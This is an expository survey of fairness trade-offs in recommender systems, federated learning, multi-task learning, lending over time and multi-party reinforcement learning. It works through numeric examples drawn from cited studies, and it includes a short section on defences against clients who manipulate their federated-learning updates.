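How much consumers lose from provider fairness depends heavily on how much their tastes differ. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study a platform that recommends one item to each user, possibly by lottery. They measure a user's utility as a share of what her favourite item would give her, and an item's utility as a share of what it would get if the platform recommended it to everybody. The platform maximises the worst-off user's utility while ensuring that every item gets at least a fraction γ of the highest utility that any recommendation policy could guarantee to all items.

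Suppose there are two items, and each user values one at 1 − ε and the other at ε, where ε is small. If half the users prefer each item, the platform can give everyone their favourite. With ε = 0.1, every user then has a utility of 1 and each item has 0.9, which is the highest utility both items can reach at once. The platform can therefore be fair to the items without lowering any user's utility.

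Now suppose that everyone prefers item 1. If the platform recommends item 2 with probability ρ, up to a half, the two minimum utilities are:

- worst-off item: ρ
- every user: ((1 − ε)(1 − ρ) + ερ) / (1 − ε) = 1 − ρ + ρε/(1 − ε)

Their sum is 1 + ρε/(1 − ε), which is at most 1 + ε. The users therefore lose almost as much as item 2 gains. When ε = 0.1 and the items are treated equally, the worst-off item has 0.5 and the users have 0.56.

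Greenwood and colleagues generalise this to any number of items and two types of user who rank the items in exactly opposite orders. They prove that users lose less from the strictest item guarantee when they are split more evenly between the two types.

Fairness can still reduce users' utility when user types are evenly split, because some items may be nobody's favourite. Suppose one type values three items at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other type values them in reverse. If all users are of one type, they lose 44% of their utility under the strictest guarantee. If the types are equally common, users still lose 21%, because the platform has to recommend the middle item to people who would prefer something else.

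### New users

Platforms know little about new users' tastes, so Greenwood and colleagues model a platform that assumes new users have the average tastes of existing ones. Without an item guarantee, the platform's error reduces the worst-off user's utility by at most half. Under the strictest guarantee, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

Suppose every reader has a very slight interest in paper 2. Beyond that, 40% of readers care only about paper 1 and 40% only about paper 3. The other 20% are new readers, split evenly between the same two tastes, but the platform can't tell who has which. It therefore estimates that a new reader is half as interested in each of papers 1 and 3 as that paper's known fans are. Papers 1 and 3 gain more from being shown to their known fans, while paper 2 gains equally little from anybody. To raise the worst-off paper as far as possible, the platform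 has to recommend paper 2 to every new reader, so new readers never get their favourite, while known fans still get theirs about 62% of the time. If the platform didn't have to protect the worst-off paper, it could choose between papers 1 and 3 by coin toss, and new readers would get their favourite half the time.

People with broad tastes can end up worse off for a similar reason. SCRUF-D's lottery, for example, is more likely to pick agents whose groups suit the user. Greenwood and colleagues cite an argument by Farastu and colleagues that such methods give users a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are.

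### A test with scientific papers

Greenwood and colleagues tested both predictions with a prototype that recommends new computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. They estimated a reader's interest in a paper from its similarity to the papers the reader had written before 2020. These estimates helped predict which papers the reader later cited, though far from perfectly. Without an item guarantee, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching any reader.

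The researchers drew samples of 200 papers and 500 readers, and varied the item guarantee from zero to its maximum. On average, the worst-off reader lost fairly little until the guarantee passed about 90% of its maximum, after which the loss rose steeply. The loss was larger when all the readers came from one cluster with similar interests. The researchers therefore recommend applying a guarantee to a platform's whole population instead of separately to each sub-market.

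One experiment tested the effect on new users by treating a random 10% of readers as unknown. On average, the worst case did not appear. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the worst-off reader's recommendations were already so poor that the guarantee could hardly make them worse. In smaller tests with other definitions of fairness, the loss from misjudging new readers seemed to grow when the guarantee was close to its maximum.

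The model also assumes that a recommendation benefits the reader and the paper equally. Greenwood and colleagues expect fairness to one side to cause larger losses for the other when the two want different things, for example when a seller profits from any click. In additional tests, diverse tastes still reduced the loss when papers benefited equally from every reader.

### Longer lists

Most platforms recommend several items at once. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design*, tested lists of one, five and ten items on MovieLens film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data. With one item, guaranteeing providers exposure left consumers almost no worse off. With longer lists, consumers lost more.

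They report that the strictest guarantee lowers average consumer utility by 15–25% with ten items, but elsewhere they mention a loss of 10–30% with five or ten items. If the loss with ten items is at most 25%, a 30% loss could only come from five-item lists, which would contradict their finding that the loss is larger for longer lists. The 15–25% range is therefore the better one to use, although they report it only from plotted curves.

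The music example shows why list length matters. The table compares each listener's best list with the best lists that give all four artists equal exposure.

| Artists on each list | Listeners' total, best lists | Listeners' total, equal exposure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 17% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0% |

Every listener has a different favourite, so when each list has one place, giving listeners their favourites also gives the items equal exposure. When each list has two places, three of the four listeners have A as their second choice, and equal exposure means that some of them cannot get it. People's favourites may vary a lot even when their next choices are the same few popular items.

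The loss falls again once the lists cover most of the catalogue, and it disappears when every list includes the whole catalogue. Real catalogues are usually far larger than any list, so platforms are more likely to be in the range where longer lists increase the loss.

Seputis and colleagues first say that fairness to providers can leave consumers no worse off because consumers far outnumber providers. But tastes must also be spread evenly. Suppose 1,000 listeners get one artist each from a choice of ten. If each artist is the favourite of 100 listeners, everyone can have their favourite and every artist reaches 100 listeners. If all the listeners prefer the same artist, this is impossible however many listeners there are. Seputis and colleagues later attribute the result to diverse tastes, which fits Greenwood and colleagues' theorem better.

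One of their flat curves may also have a trivial explanation. The MovieLens data has 943 consumers and 1,680 films. If the test used all of them, one recommendation per consumer could not reach every film. The highest possible minimum exposure would then be zero, and even the strictest guarantee would place no constraint on the recommendations.

Consumers lost much less utility under less strict guarantees. In a separate test with 500 consumers and 500 providers from the Amazon data, guaranteeing half the maximum exposure left consumers with 95% of their best possible utility when lists had ten items, and 94% when they had 25. In the arXiv prototype, too, only guarantees near the maximum caused large losses. FairRec's losses were small with lists of up to 20 items, so even the full guarantee does not always reduce utility much when lists are long.

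Seputis and colleagues also found that moderate guarantees increased simulated sales. In their simulation, each provider's item sells out after one purchase, so spreading recommendations avoids sending many consumers to the same item. A streaming service would not get this benefit, because its songs never sell out. The simulated gains in sales value are even weaker evidence, because Seputis and colleagues assumed that less popular providers' items were worth more.

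### Evidence from live platforms

All the losses above come from calculations on stored data, which usually treat estimated relevance scores as people's true preferences. FairRec and the study by Seputis and colleagues also assume that people pay equal attention to every place on a list. Results may not even carry over from one dataset to another. *The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared fair re-ranking methods in more than 20 combinations of dataset and underlying model, and the order of the methods from best to worst varied widely.

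Real systems also learn from what they show people. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a short-video platform that showed users reminders to sleep. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% because the reminders revealed strong demand for the content they promoted, and the recommender adapted to it. The effect, which a calculation on stored data would have missed, lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

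Simulations can include such reactions, but the timing of the reactions is hard to calibrate. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a month-long experiment on a platform for short-term jobs. Changing the recommendations shifted exposure at once, while matches between workers and jobs changed only gradually. The researchers used a simulation to look beyond the month, but could not say how much real time each simulated round represented.

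*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* notes that researchers outside industry can rarely run live experiments. The usual design, which gives a random half of users the new version, also works poorly in marketplaces because, as *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) explains, participants interfere with each other. For instance, guests who see a new hotel ranking may book rooms that guests in the comparison group would otherwise have taken, which exaggerates the benefit of the ranking.

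Experiments that split only users are especially likely to miss effects on providers, since both groups of users see the same providers. The video platform Kwai therefore divides both its creators and its users into groups, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025). Even then, a single experiment is usually too short to show whether more creators become active. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020) note in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* that one side of a market often has too few participants for precise results. Their design removes the bias from interference in markets where buyers have set budgets.

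Better recommendations can spread exposure without any fairness rule, but they may not help the least-seen providers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. Improving the recommender increased total viewing and moved some of it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, but it hardly benefited the most obscure titles.

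The most direct evidence from a live platform on the cost of provider fairness comes from VolunteerMatch, a site that connects volunteers with organisations. Its old ranking was designed to maximise sign-ups and kept showing the same few opportunities at the top. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* defines equity as the number of opportunities that get at least one sign-up in a week. Its analysis favoured rules that penalise an opportunity after each sign-up, which inspired a new ranking called SmartSort.

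In large field experiments in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California, 8% more opportunities in each region got at least one response with SmartSort, with no significant fall in total sign-ups (Stanford, 2026). VolunteerMatch made SmartSort its default. A small fall could have gone undetected, and sign-up counts don't measure whether volunteers liked their opportunities less. The goal of one sign-up a week was also much weaker than the near-maximal guarantees that required large trade-offs in the arXiv prototype.

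## How can one model be fair to many data holders or tasks?

Hospitals that train a model together usually all get the same model, whereas a marketplace can show each user a different list. A change to the shared model that helps one hospital's patients may therefore harm another's. A similar conflict arises when one model learns several tasks, because the tasks share its parameters.

*Federated learning* lets organisations or devices, known as clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. The standard method, federated averaging, repeats three steps:

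1. A central server sends the current model to some of the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the new parameters.
3. The server averages these parameters, usually weighting each client by how much data it has.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* that weighting clients by how much data they hold can favour those with a lot of it. A hospital with 9,000 of 10,000 records gets 90% of the weight. Equal weights would favour typical clients instead. If nine of ten hospitals treat similar patients, the tenth still has little influence.

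Some clients may hardly take part. According to *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2025), many systems choose clients by criteria such as bandwidth or accuracy, which excludes those with weaker equipment or data.

### Equal accuracy, protection or reward?

Suppose hospitals A and B each want to estimate the average recovery time of their own patients. A has 20 records and B has 80. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, give a formula for the expected squared error in such cases. Let the variance between patients be 100 and the variance between hospitals' true averages be 1. If the shared estimate gives A's data a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w, the errors are:

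- A: 5w² + 1.25(1 − w)² + 2(1 − w)²
- B: 5w² + 1.25(1 − w)² + 2w²

The first two terms come from having few records, and the last from using another hospital's patients.

| Arrangement | A's error | B's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital works alone | 5.00 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| Shared, weighted by data (w = 0.2) | 2.28 | 1.08 | 2.1 |
| Shared, equal errors (w = 0.5) | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.0 |
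| Shared, lowest worst error (w = 0.39) | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.3 |
| Each hospital has its own best mix | 1.97 | 1.06 | 1.9 |

Equal accuracy is worse for both hospitals here than protecting the worst-off client. Under either one, B has a larger error than it would have alone, so it has a reason to leave. Weighting the hospitals by how much data they have benefits both, but A's error is then about twice B's.

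**Reward in proportion to contribution** would require A's error to be four times B's, because B has four times as much data. No shared estimate can do this, since A's error is at most 2.6 times B's even if the server ignores A's data. The server would have to deliberately give A a worse model. Donahue and Kleinberg mention methods that reward larger contributors with more powerful versions of the model. When clients contribute different amounts, their errors can't be both equal and inversely proportional to their contributions.

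Part of the conflict comes from using a single model. If each hospital mixes the two averages to suit itself best, A does as well as it can under any shared estimate, and B does better than under data weighting. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that with such personalised models, smaller clients always have lower errors than proportionality would imply. With one shared model, smaller clients may have higher errors than proportionality would imply, but then at least one client would do better alone.

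The fair rule depends partly on why A has so few records. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, imagine three hospitals that train a model to classify brain tumours. If one hospital is small because it is rural, the others may join mainly to help it. If one has poor scanners because it is underfunded, the hospitals may want equal accuracy for all patients. If one chose not to invest in good images, they may want to reward the others. If each region sees different tumours, they may want the highest overall accuracy.

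Carey and Wu's method can pursue any of these aims, but only one at a time. It uses an estimate of the noise in each client's data both to identify disadvantaged clients and to measure contributions. Noisy data can therefore be a reason either to help a hospital or to give it less, and someone who knows the hospital's circumstances has to decide which.

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) uses core stability, a condition from cooperative game theory meant to ensure that no group of clients has good reason to break away. Its method maximises the product of the clients' utilities. On three datasets, it achieved core stability with about the same utility as federated averaging.

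### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question the assumption that a model's future users will resemble its training data. A phone may take part in training only when it is charging and online, for example, so the data may over-represent some owners. They therefore choose the model that does best under the least favourable mixture of clients:

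minimise over models: the maximum over λ of Σ λₖFₖ

Here Fₖ is client k's average loss, and the weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest loss in it, so allowing every mixture gives minimax fairness between clients. The designer can also allow only some mixtures. Training is a learner–regulator game like the one in the section on algorithms.

One of their examples shows why more data may not help. Two clients have equal amounts of data. All of the first client's cases are positive and half of the second's are, but the model has no information that distinguishes the clients. With averaging, it predicts a 75% chance of a positive for everyone, which gives a logarithmic loss of 0.29 for the first client and 0.84 for the second. The agnostic model predicts 50%, so both have a loss of 0.69. This lowers the second client's loss by 0.14 and raises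 the first's by 0.41, however many records they have.

The method is less suitable for large numbers of phones. If every mixture is allowed, its theoretical guarantee is roughly as weak as if the model were trained on only the smallest client's data, and a phone typically has only a few hundred examples, according to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021). Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients and protecting the groups instead.

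They tested the method on the Adult census data, treating the 413 people with doctorates as one client and the 32,148 people without as the other. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5% for people with doctorates but fell from 82.2% to 80.2% for everyone else. In a population with the same mix, the model would make about 80 more mistakes among everyone else for each one it avoided among people with doctorates. Someone would need a strong reason to give people with doctorates such priority.

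### q-fair federated learning

Li and colleagues proposed a less rigid method. It minimises

Σ pₖFₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

where pₖ is client k's ordinary weight, such as its share of the data, and q sets how strongly the method favours clients with high losses. Each client's gradient then has a weight of pₖFₖ^q. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and losses of 1 and 3. The weights on their gradients are in the ratio 1:1 if q = 0, 1:3 if q = 1 and 1:9 if q = 2. As the second client's loss falls, so does its extra weight.

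Setting q to 0 gives federated averaging, and a very large q approaches the agnostic method. The formula applies the alpha-fair idea to losses. A moderate q may not be enough to protect a small client. If the client with a loss of 1 has 90% of the data and the client with a loss of 3 has 10%, the larger client still has three times the smaller one's weight when q = 1, and their weights are equal only when q = 2.

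In the original experiments, Li and colleagues compared q = 0 with a value of q chosen for each dataset. The table shows test accuracy.

| Dataset | q | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 → 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Vehicle sensors | 0 → 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
| Tweets | 0 → 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
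| Shakespeare's plays | 0 → 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The worst-served clients gained a lot of accuracy on three of the datasets, and average accuracy changed little. But the chosen values of q ranged from 0.001 to 5, so an organisation cannot copy a value that worked elsewhere. Sampling all clients equally gave test accuracy that was less even across clients, possibly because the models overfitted the smallest clients' few examples.

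Li and colleagues describe their aim as more uniform accuracy. Carey and Wu argue that the method is a compromise between the highest total and the best result for the worst-off. Their description is more accurate, because the formula's value always improves when one client's loss falls and no other client's rises, even if the gap between clients grows.

### Later tests and dishonest clients

Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), however, found that average accuracy fell as q rose, especially when clients had different kinds of data. Their paper, *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, tested values of q from 0 to 10 on four datasets, including brain scans and card fraud. Differences between clients' losses generally shrank when encryption protected the updates. Attackers could also learn somewhat more about the training data at higher values of q.

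These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, who picked a suitable q for each dataset. The tests also combined q-fair learning with privacy protection, and accuracy fell more when that protection added noise to the updates than when it used encryption. Accuracy is a poor measure for the fraud data, where 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent, so a model that never detects fraud is 99.8% accurate.

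A more basic problem is that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have high losses, as *FedPCA* (2025) points out. Giving these clients more weight helps those with rare data but lets the wrong labels damage the model, while filtering out high losses protects the model from wrong labels but hurts the clients with rare data.

Dishonest clients can exploit this. In some versions of q-fair learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss to the power q and sends only the result. With q = 1, an honest client with a loss of 3 and an update of size 1 sends a message of size 3. A dishonest client with a loss of 1 can send a message of the same size by tripling its update. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a system by adding four corrupted clients to ten honest ones in each round. On one image dataset, the accuracy of plain q-fair learning fell from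 77% to about 14% under several kinds of attack, and some training runs collapsed.

The defence gives the server 20 trusted examples of each class. The server checks whether each update could plausibly come from a mixture of those classes and rejects the most suspicious ones. Under the worst attack, this raised accuracy by 4 to 30 percentage points over the best alternative, and the server rejected less than 10% of honest updates from high-loss clients. The supporting theory assumes that honest clients differ only in how common each class is, which would not hold for a hospital whose patients have unusual symptoms of a common disease.

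Other defences detect changes over time. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), when a client began to manipulate its reported losses, they spiked, and the server reduced the client's weight. A client that exaggerated its losses steadily from the first round might be harder to catch.

Clients may also misreport out of self-interest rather than malice. Suppose two hospitals have true averages of 10 and 12 days, and the server takes the midpoint, 11. If the first reports 8, the shared estimate becomes 10, which is correct for its own patients but less accurate for the other hospital's. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that clients with different data can gain by misreporting and that this may harm the model. It presents payments that provably remove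 the incentive under one standard training method. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) rewards clients whose reports agree with those of their peers. Honest reporting earned the most in its tests, although such a scheme might under-reward an honest client with unusual data.

### Tasks as bargaining parties

In *multi-task learning*, one model learns several tasks at once. For example, a self-driving car may need to detect lanes, objects and free space. Using one model saves computation, but the tasks' gradients can conflict. If two losses have gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), their sum is (3, 1). A step against that sum lowers the first loss at a rate of 12 but raises the second at a rate of 2.

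Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each task as a party to a negotiation. A task's utility is the rate at which a step lowers its loss, and if there is no agreement the model stays as it is. Their method, Nash-MTL, considers all steps of a fixed length and picks the one with the highest product of utilities:

1. Let gᵢ be task i's gradient and d the direction that the model moves against. Task i's loss falls at the rate gᵢ·d.
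2. At the highest product, d is a weighted sum of the gradients, and each task's weight wᵢ is proportional to 1/(gᵢ·d). Tasks that improve slowly therefore get more weight.
3. If the gradients are the columns of a matrix G, the weights solve GᵀGw = 1/w, where 1/w is taken entry by entry.

With two tasks, this means scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. In the example, the direction is (0.29, 0.71), and the losses fall at rates of 1.17 and 0.41. The Nash product does not depend on units, so a task cannot dominate merely because its loss is measured on a larger scale.

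*Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (Ban and Ji, 2024) replaces the product with the alpha-fair family, so the weights solve GᵀGw = w^(−1/α). The table shows the paper's method, FairGrad, applied to the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1) from the section on algorithms, with steps of equal length.

| α | Rule | Rate for task 1 | Rate for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain sum | 1.79 | 0.45 |
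| 1 | Nash-MTL | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Between Nash and max-min | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| Very large | Max-min (multi-gradient descent) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

These rules divide the progress made in one step, and the negotiation starts again from the new model at the next step. They do not guarantee that the total improvement will be divided fairly.

### Does bargaining beat plain averaging?

Researchers usually compare a shared model with separate models for each task. The table shows the average percentage by which shared models did worse than separate ones in Ban and Ji's tests on 11 molecular properties and 40 attributes of faces in photographs.

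| Method | Molecules | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of losses | 177.6 | 4.15 |
| Random weights | 203.8 | 1.46 |
| Sum of the logarithms of the losses | 77.8 | 7.20 |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0 | 2.84 |
| FairGrad | 57.9 | 0.37 |

On the molecule data, most of the improvement over the plain sum seems to come from removing differences in scale, since adding the logarithms of the losses does that without considering conflicts. On the face data, random weights beat Nash-MTL. Even the best shared model was much worse than separate models at predicting the molecules' properties, so an organisation that can afford separate models may not need a bargaining method.

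Bargaining looked better in a test by Navon and colleagues, in which a simulated robot learned ten actions. Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for separate models and 49% for a basic shared model, but it took more than five times as long to train as the basic model. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps removed nearly all of the extra time and lowered the success rate to 87%.

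The plain sum may also do badly in such comparisons because researchers have not tuned it well. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested the plain sum with standard techniques from single-task training, such as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The plain sum then matched or beat complex methods on popular benchmarks. The paper suggests that many of those methods work partly because they also regularise the model. The success of random weights on the faces fits this explanation, because random weights do nothing to resolve conflicts between tasks. A developer should therefore try a well-tuned sum, with the losses on comparable scales, before a more complex method.

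### When a task stands for people

Nobody is wronged if a model predicts one property of a molecule less accurately than another. "Fairness" between such tasks is only a way to train a better model. The same is true of *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), in which the bargaining parties are components of a single network. Equal treatment may even be undesirable. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives tasks unequal bargaining weights, which makes sense if some tasks are there only to help the model learn the main one.

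Fairness between tasks matters when different people depend on different tasks. If each task is translating from a different language, poor performance on one language disadvantages its speakers. But if every passenger in a car relies on both lane detection and object detection, the developer should weight the tasks by how dangerous their errors are, because equal progress on both doesn't protect any particular group of passengers.

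The same question applies to clients in federated learning. In another experiment, Mohri and colleagues treated documents and conversations as two clients of one language model. The agnostic method made the model better at predicting documents and worse at predicting conversations. This moves a benefit from conversation writers to document writers if they are different people. But if the same people write both, it only changes which part of their writing the model predicts well, and they could reasonably prefer whichever version helps them more overall.

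## What changes when decisions have effects over time?

The trade-offs described so far come from applying a rule once to a fixed set of people. But a loan also affects the borrower's later applications. If she repays it, her credit score rises, and if she defaults, her score falls and the next lender may refuse her. A comparison based only on past data misses these effects, so it can be wrong about who benefits from a rule.

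### How a parity rule can hurt the group it protects

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In the model, refusals leave the average unchanged, repayments raise it and defaults lower it.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. Borrowing then raises her score on average only if her chance of repaying is above 2/3. The lender in the first section earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 30 on a default, so it lends only to people whose chance is above 3/4. Because the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, lending purely for profit cannot lower a group's average score. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even point is normally the higher one, since a lender can lose the whole loan but earns only interest.

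Suppose that repayment chances are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 50% of A and 6.25% of B, and the average score in B rises by 1.5 points. If the lender must satisfy independence by approving the same share of both groups, the outcome depends on the size of group B.

| Group B's share of applicants | Approval rate in both groups | Change in B's average score |
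|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | +2.1 |
| 30% | 32% | +0.3 |
| 10% | 43% | −3.9 |

When B makes up half of the applicants, the lender settles on an approval rate well below A's original 50%, and most of the extra loans in B go to people who are likely to benefit. When B makes up only a tenth, bad loans to B cost the lender little in total, so it keeps lending to many people in A and approves 43% of B, including some with only a 45% chance of repaying. When B makes up 30%, its average still rises, but by less than it would without the rule.

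The change in B's average score first rises with the approval rate and then falls. In this example, it peaks at 2.5 points when the lender approves about 17% of B, and it turns negative above 33%.

Equal opportunity can do the same kind of harm by expanding lending too far. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, where the bank refused 20 reliable borrowers. Liu and colleagues found settings where independence harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true, so neither criterion is generally safer.

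The case for both criteria is stronger if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. The lender then starts out lending too little to that group, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to make it lend too much.

Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, while limiting how much profit the lender loses. In the example with equally large groups, approving 17% of B would raise its average score by 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 under independence, at about a seventh of the cost to the lender. But A's approval rate would still be three times B's. The lender would also need a good model of how loans affect people, and a credit score is only a rough measure of whether someone is better off.

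### When the fairer policy is also better for the lender

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a fairer policy can turn out better for the lender too. They use a framework called *performative prediction*, in which a model changes the population it makes decisions about. Their comparison has three steps:

1. On past data, they find the policies that minimise (1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness, for many values of the fairness weight λ between 0 and 1. All these policies are Pareto-optimal on that data.
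2. Each policy makes its decisions, and people's scores change. Scores can rise after a repayment and fall after a default, while a refusal leaves them the same or lowers them.
3. Each policy then decides again, using the new scores. One policy beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives in this second round and better on one.

An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying is at the lender's break-even point in the example above, so the lender expects no profit from her first loan. If repaying raised her chance to 85%, the lender would expect to earn 10 × 0.85 − 30 × 0.15 = 4 on her next loan. If she defaulted, it would refuse her next time and lose nothing more. Approving her first loan therefore adds 0.75 × 4 = 3 to the lender's expected profit in the second round, while refusing it adds nothing.

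Under **max-min fairness**, raising the fairness weight never lowers either group's approval rate. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every weight below some positive level is worse than some higher weight if approving people at the break-even point in the disadvantaged group leaves them, on average, less costly for the lender than refusing them would. If the lender counts only the profits and losses on its loans, this condition holds whenever repaying raises people's scores.

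Under **egalitarian fairness**, the lender may also narrow the gap by refusing more people in the better-off group, but it then loses future profit from them. A higher weight is then better only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the better-off group. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the better-off group, since that could open a new gap.

If the fairness measure counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, a refusal must also not lower someone's score more than a default does. Otherwise, refused applicants may become so much less creditworthy that they no longer count as wrongly refused, and the measure improves as they become worse off.

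Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants, 88% white and 12% Black, using FICO data on credit scores and repayment. The lender gained 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default, and a default lowered the applicant's score by 150 points. The most profitable threshold for Black applicants on the original data was about 655. The table shows the results for max-min fairness.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights that lose to a fairer policy | Black applicants' threshold at the lowest remaining weight |
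|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | 550 |

At these weights, the threshold for white applicants did not change. Egalitarian fairness, tested with a gain of 75 points, raised that threshold from about 600 to 700 as its weight approached 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the lender did best in the second round with no weight on fairness, so the trade-off remained.

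These results probably overstate the lender's gain, because they count only the second round. The extra loans below a score of 655 lose money in the first round, so a lender that counted both rounds would prefer a smaller change. The lender would also benefit only if borrowers came back instead of taking their improved scores to a competitor. In this model, nobody's score can rise after a refusal, whereas real applicants may raise their scores in other ways.

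The lender can also gain because borrowers have become worse off. Suppose its loss is measured by its error rate, which includes refusals of people who would have repaid. Refusing someone with a 50% chance of repaying is wrong half the time. If the lender approves her and she defaults, her chance of repaying another loan might fall to 10%. Refusing her would then be wrong only 10% of the time, which lowers the lender's error rate.

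Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with scores that could only fall. Giving fairness more weight lowered Black applicants' average chance of repaying, but it also lowered the lender's error rate. The fairer policies therefore came out ahead when the lender counted errors, but not when it counted profits and losses. The fairness measure did not reveal the harm either, because it counted refusals rather than changes in scores. Someone who defaulted and was then refused counted the same in the second round as someone refused both times, although the defaulter's score had fallen further.

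### Several parties, many decisions

*Reinforcement learning* trains systems to make a series of decisions. At each step, the system observes the current situation, or *state*, and takes an action, which produces a reward and may change the state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, each party can receive its own reward at each step, so a policy has one return per party. A welfare function can combine these returns into one number.

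As with the earlier coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it matters whether the welfare function applies to the expected returns or to the returns in each run. Suppose a system hands out two rewards of 1 to two parties. It can flip a coin and give both to the winner, or it can give each party one in turn.

| Policy | Returns in each run | Expected returns | Nash product of expected returns | Average Nash product per run |
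|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin flip | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Alternation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, likewise consider expected returns more suitable when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. Expected returns are still a poor guide if each run involves different people, because those who lose in one run cannot make up the loss in later ones.

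Taking turns can also make repeated games fairer. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) give the example of two players who go out together, one preferring films and the other ballet. Whoever leads gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the same player leads ten times, the totals are 20 and 10, but if they take turns, both get 15.

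### Why fairness may need memory or randomness

A policy that depends only on the current state cannot alternate between parties if that state is always the same. It can only favour one party every time or draw lots. Siddique and colleagues' paper on fair reinforcement learning includes an example where ignoring the past leads to the wrong choice. Two parties have already received 10 and 0, and the paper uses a generalised Gini function with weights of 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher.

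| Action | Further rewards | Score ignoring the past | Totals including the past | Score including the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Second | (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

A policy based only on the new rewards picks the second action because it splits them equally. If the policy also accounts for past rewards, it picks the first action, which makes the parties' total rewards equal. The system can account for past rewards by storing them for each party as part of the state.

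Randomness can help even with a single decision. In an example by Kim and colleagues, who developed the FairDICE method, one action gives two parties returns of (1, 4) and another gives (3, 1), so the Nash products are 4 and 3. If the policy takes the first action with probability p, the product of the expected returns is (3 − 2p)(1 + 3p). This is highest at p = 7/12, where the expected returns are about (1.83, 2.75) and their product is about 5.04, which is more than any policy without randomness can achieve.

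The lottery's advantage depends on taking the product of expected returns. If we instead take the product in each run and then average, the lottery scores 7/12 × 4 + 5/12 × 3 = 3.58, which is less than the 4 from always taking the first action.

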